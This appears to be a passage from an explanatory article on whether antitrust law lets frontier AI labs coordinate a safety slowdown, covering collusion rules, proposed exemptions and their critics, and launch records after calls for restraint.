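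The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, under a separate law that private plaintiffs can't use. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe a plan for ending a price war. Valassis settled, so no court decided how far the rule extends to public remarks, let alone to an essay about safety.

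### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by Huamani. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

They can both be right, because they are talking about different things. A lab can hire evaluators, improve its security or publish its test results whatever its rivals do. But it can't slow the whole industry alone, and how much it loses by trying depends on whether the others follow. Felstead thinks the legal fear is justified for a joint slowdown. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is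 in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety might not work as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient if an agreement addressed a catastrophic risk to people who never bought the product. But to test this, the companies would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times their customers' losses.

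The legal risk of a pause depends on how labs design it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that lab pauses and other labs pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, but high if the labs sign a contract with one another. An intermediate version, in which each lab signs separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a contract between labs, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. But the features that would make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the labs made an agreement.

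Opponents of an exemption mostly doubt the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together could protect existing leaders from new competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration later described the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

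Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws so they could work together. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

The disagreement is partly about how broad the exemption would be. Law360 describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver for conversations. Such a waiver could exclude prices, customers and launch dates, and would answer much of Ferguson's objection. But it would do much less for a slowdown, because the labs could discuss one but still couldn't commit to it. Congress has considered a narrow exemption before. Gold (2026),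 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a limited exemption for AI companies at one stage of the year's defence bill negotiations.

The labs may also have more freedom than they think. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with different amounts of protection. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A 1984 law, since extended, lets joint research projects register with the government and limits the damages they would face, though it is aimed at joint research, not at holding products back. Felstead (2026) argued earlier, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, that policymakers already had the tools to reassure the labs. The Justice Department and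 the FTC have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of risk, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in his second essay, proposing that the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Labs wouldn't have to promise each other anything. But Congress would have to pass such a statute. In June, Felstead saw no sign that it was about to, though several bills were under discussion by December.

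### Launches after the calls for restraint

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a former White House official who still advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Launch dates are a rough way to check whether labs slowed down. The four companies in the class action made nine main launches in the 74 days from 1 July to 12 September, and another nine in the 79 days from 13 September to the end of November.

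If the labs secretly agreed to launch less, the agreement had no visible effect. Progress in capability didn't slow, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index at about twice the usual rate. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a single November newsletter, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

But these launches are a poor test of sincerity, because most of the work on them came before the essay. Anthropic had already given METR a version of Opus 5.5 when Amodei published the essay. If a lab decided in September to train its next model more slowly, its launches would change little for months, and it might go on selling cheaper versions of its existing models. Frequent launches are also compatible with the slower growth in capability that Amodei asked for.

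The better evidence of restraint comes from decisions that each lab made alone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies gave something up, but neither decision depended on a rival's promise. The pretraining delay is the first step Anthropic has explicitly tied to pacing that should also eventually affect a launch date. Pretraining is due to start in January, so that launch is unlikely before the spring of 2027.
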